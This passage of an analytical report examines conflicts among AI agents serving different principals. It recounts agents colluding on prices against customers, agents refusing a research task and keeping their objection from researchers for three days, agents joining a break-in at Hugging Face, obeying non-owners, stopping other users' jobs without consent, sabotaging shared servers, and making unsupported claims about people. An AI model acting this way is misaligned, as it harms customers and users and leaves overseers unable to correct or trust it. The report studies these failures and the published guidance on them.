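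The people affected may not know about an agreement between agents. In a pricing experiment, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public list. These agents served their principals' interests at the expense of customers, whereas the contest went against the interests of the losing agents' own principals.

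Agents can also talk each other out of a task without negotiating. In another case from the *Risk Report*, which 凤凰网 also summarises, researchers asked a group of agents to find training data that would make a model misaligned but that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in the group's shared notes that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then also refused to continue. A supervisor found out after three days, when work was going more slowly than expected. The objection may have been reasonable, but if the first agent had raised it with the researchers, they could have explained the purpose of the work or cancelled it on the first day.

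The same limit applies when agents encourage each other to act. In July 2026, OpenAI agents joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Other agents had already begun the break-in, but that did not give the agents that joined permission to take part.

Agents don't always keep track of whose orders they should follow, even when dealing with humans. In Shapira's *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, files and command-line access, sometimes trying to mislead them. Some agents carried out instructions from people who were not their owners. The researchers were looking for failures, so the study doesn't show how common this is.

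The case against the handover seems stronger, but the agents can still agree on a lot. They can stop changing the server, restore the Python version and keep each new version on its own branch. Each agent is then only pausing its own work, and its user can reverse the decision later. The agents can even run the contest, as long as they report the results to their users and let them choose. Waiting for that choice does little harm while the Python backend still works. If it were failing and nobody answered, the agents could justify running the fastest version, provided they told their users the choice was temporary. A user can also give an agent more freedom in advance, for example by telling it to use whichever language performs best.

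### Agents of different users that share a resource

Users' requests usually conflict because there isn't enough of something for everyone. Direct contradictions, such as three orders to use three different languages, are less common. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied conflicts over limited resources with 77 scenarios in four settings. It compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent. The agents could message each other in some teams but not in others. The study normally ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

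In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight allowance of tokens. In a typical example, their jobs need 288 million tokens but the allowance is 100 million. Each agent can submit jobs and stop or shrink anyone else's. In another setting, four programmers want their changes merged before a deadline, but the testing system can't get through them all in time. In a third, a clinic is fully booked, and an agent has to move a routine appointment to fit in an urgent patient, then rebook the patient it moved. The table gives the results for two Claude models, with teams that could send messages.

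| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: one agent / team | Sonnet 5: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token allowance | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 30% | 32% / 12% |
| Merging changes | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 81% | 93% / 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with the moved patient rebooked | 84% / 71% | 74% / 65% |

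In the last setting, a group orders food, reserves a restaurant or books a trip together, and one member makes a special request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent included this request in the final order or booking about twice as often as a team of agents did.

In the token setting, as teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5 and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. Deferring can be sensible for one agent, but if nearly all agents defer, much of the allowance goes unused overnight.

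Agents from OpenAI and Alibaba stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run on average. Sonnet 5's agents did so about once every two runs, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, probably because stopping a low-value job frees tokens for a more valuable one. But the score doesn't account for consent, and users whose jobs were stopped may not consider the result better.

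Direct messages did not always help. In the clinic scenarios that both kinds of team ran, Opus 5's agents succeeded 81% of the time without direct messages and 70% with them. Agents without direct messages could still exchange information through the patients' notes and the shared calendar. For more than half of the patients they failed, Opus 5's agents put off the appointment to a later day because they avoided moving a routine appointment.

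In the group bookings, messages often arrived too late. Somebody had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of the completed runs, but that agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67% of them. The rest were stale reads. Late messages can't explain all the failures, because agents that had the message still honoured the request only 56% to 68% of the time, compared with 19% to 36% for those that didn't. In roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the runs, at least one agent made an edit that went against the request, such as adding an item somebody had declined.

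In more than half of the Claude teams' group bookings, an agent also made a claim about a person without evidence. A Claude model identified these claims, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's. Even so, an agent should be cautious when a peer reports what another user wants.

### Which fixes worked where

The researchers tried to fix the Claude teams, and different settings needed different fixes.

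| Setting | What often went wrong | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token allowance | Nobody decided which jobs mattered most | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value | Better than a single agent with 4 or 8 users, but not in the largest teams |
| Merging changes | Agents merged less valuable changes first | Telling everyone the order of priority, with a lead that drops the last change | 97% of the best possible value |
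| Clinic | Agents put urgent patients off | Instructions to book a visit the same day, act on what relatives report and finish the booking before ending the call | 95% success for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5 |
| Group bookings | Agents completed the order before reading their messages | Software that blocks the order until the agent has read them | 73% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62% of failed Sonnet 5 runs succeeded on a second try |

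When failed group-booking runs were tried again without any fix, 46% of the Opus 5 runs and 30% of the Sonnet 5 runs succeeded, so the figures for group bookings should be compared with these rates. Allowing only a lead agent to place the order gave almost the same results as no fix, since a lead can also act before reading its messages. Like Cursor's version check, the block stops an agent from acting on outdated information.

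In the token setting, even a lead that could only give advice improved the results, so the teams did not need a lead who could overrule them. When merging changes, Opus 5's agents did about as well without a lead as with one, once they knew the order of priority. This suggests that the teams mainly needed to know what mattered most. On Anthropic's shared server, that would mean someone with authority over the backend choosing a language. A lead agent that had only the three contradictory orders would have no basis for choosing one.

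In *Aligning AI Teams*, Jones (2026) found a related problem in teams of agents that shared one task, such as building a system to help hospitals detect sepsis. Agents in a team were less likely than a single agent to check whether the whole system was safe. When a problem came up, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's responsibility. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but it did help to put one agent in charge of safety or have a coordinator write down the safety requirements.

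A single agent for everyone did better than an unaided team in most of these comparisons, but that isn't always an option. Users at different companies may not want one agent to read all their requests, and agents that meet by chance have no lead. Language models helped to write every scenario in *Worse Together*, so real disputes may be messier. Paliskara and colleagues plan to release 74 of the scenarios as a benchmark called MAMUBench, but they estimate that one pass with a messaging team of Opus 5 agents uses about 3.4 billion tokens, which few other researchers could afford.

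### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It lists Claude's principals as Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and users. Claude should treat instructions from an agent that isn't a principal as information and is not obliged to follow them. It should be courteous to such agents, though it may be wary of one that clearly has bad intentions.

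The constitution also says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time during long tasks. Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and carrying on with something else, or making choices that are easy to reverse. It should be especially careful with destructive actions, because pausing for approval is most likely to be worth the delay just before one of them.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank OpenAI's instructions above those from developers, and developers' instructions above those from users. Text that a model reads in a file or gets from a tool has no authority by default. The Model Spec also tells models to consider the side effects of their actions and be careful with those that are hard to undo.

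Under either document, a note another agent leaves on a server is only information. The TypeScript agent can learn from it that somebody else has orders to use Rust, but the note can't cancel the order to use TypeScript. An agent that loses a contest should therefore report the result to its user and let the user decide. The agents that explained their orders, cleaned up and asked for a human came much closer to following the guidance, although most of them had probably done damage first.

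The sabotage clearly conflicts with it. When a Mythos Preview agent considered taking away two other agents' access, the agent called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this harm against an endless fight that would make the server unusable. It could have avoided both by no longer changing the server and asking its user what to do. OpenAI's rule that Codex should stop and ask about unexpected changes would have prevented much of the conflict if the agents had followed it from the start.

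Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution for Claude that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes making agents pursue the right goals in the way users want as one of the harder unsolved problems, and says that this requires an agent to know when to stop and ask. But an agent that is sure it is under attack may see no reason to ask.

The guidance may also need more detail on how agents should deal with each other. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the constitution for giving little thought to communication between agents. Under a rule that a peer's instructions are only information, the Go agent doesn't have to obey the Rust agent, but it also needs to know what it may promise to end the conflict. It could safely promise to stop changing the server until their users have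 replied, but only its user can agree to give up on Go.
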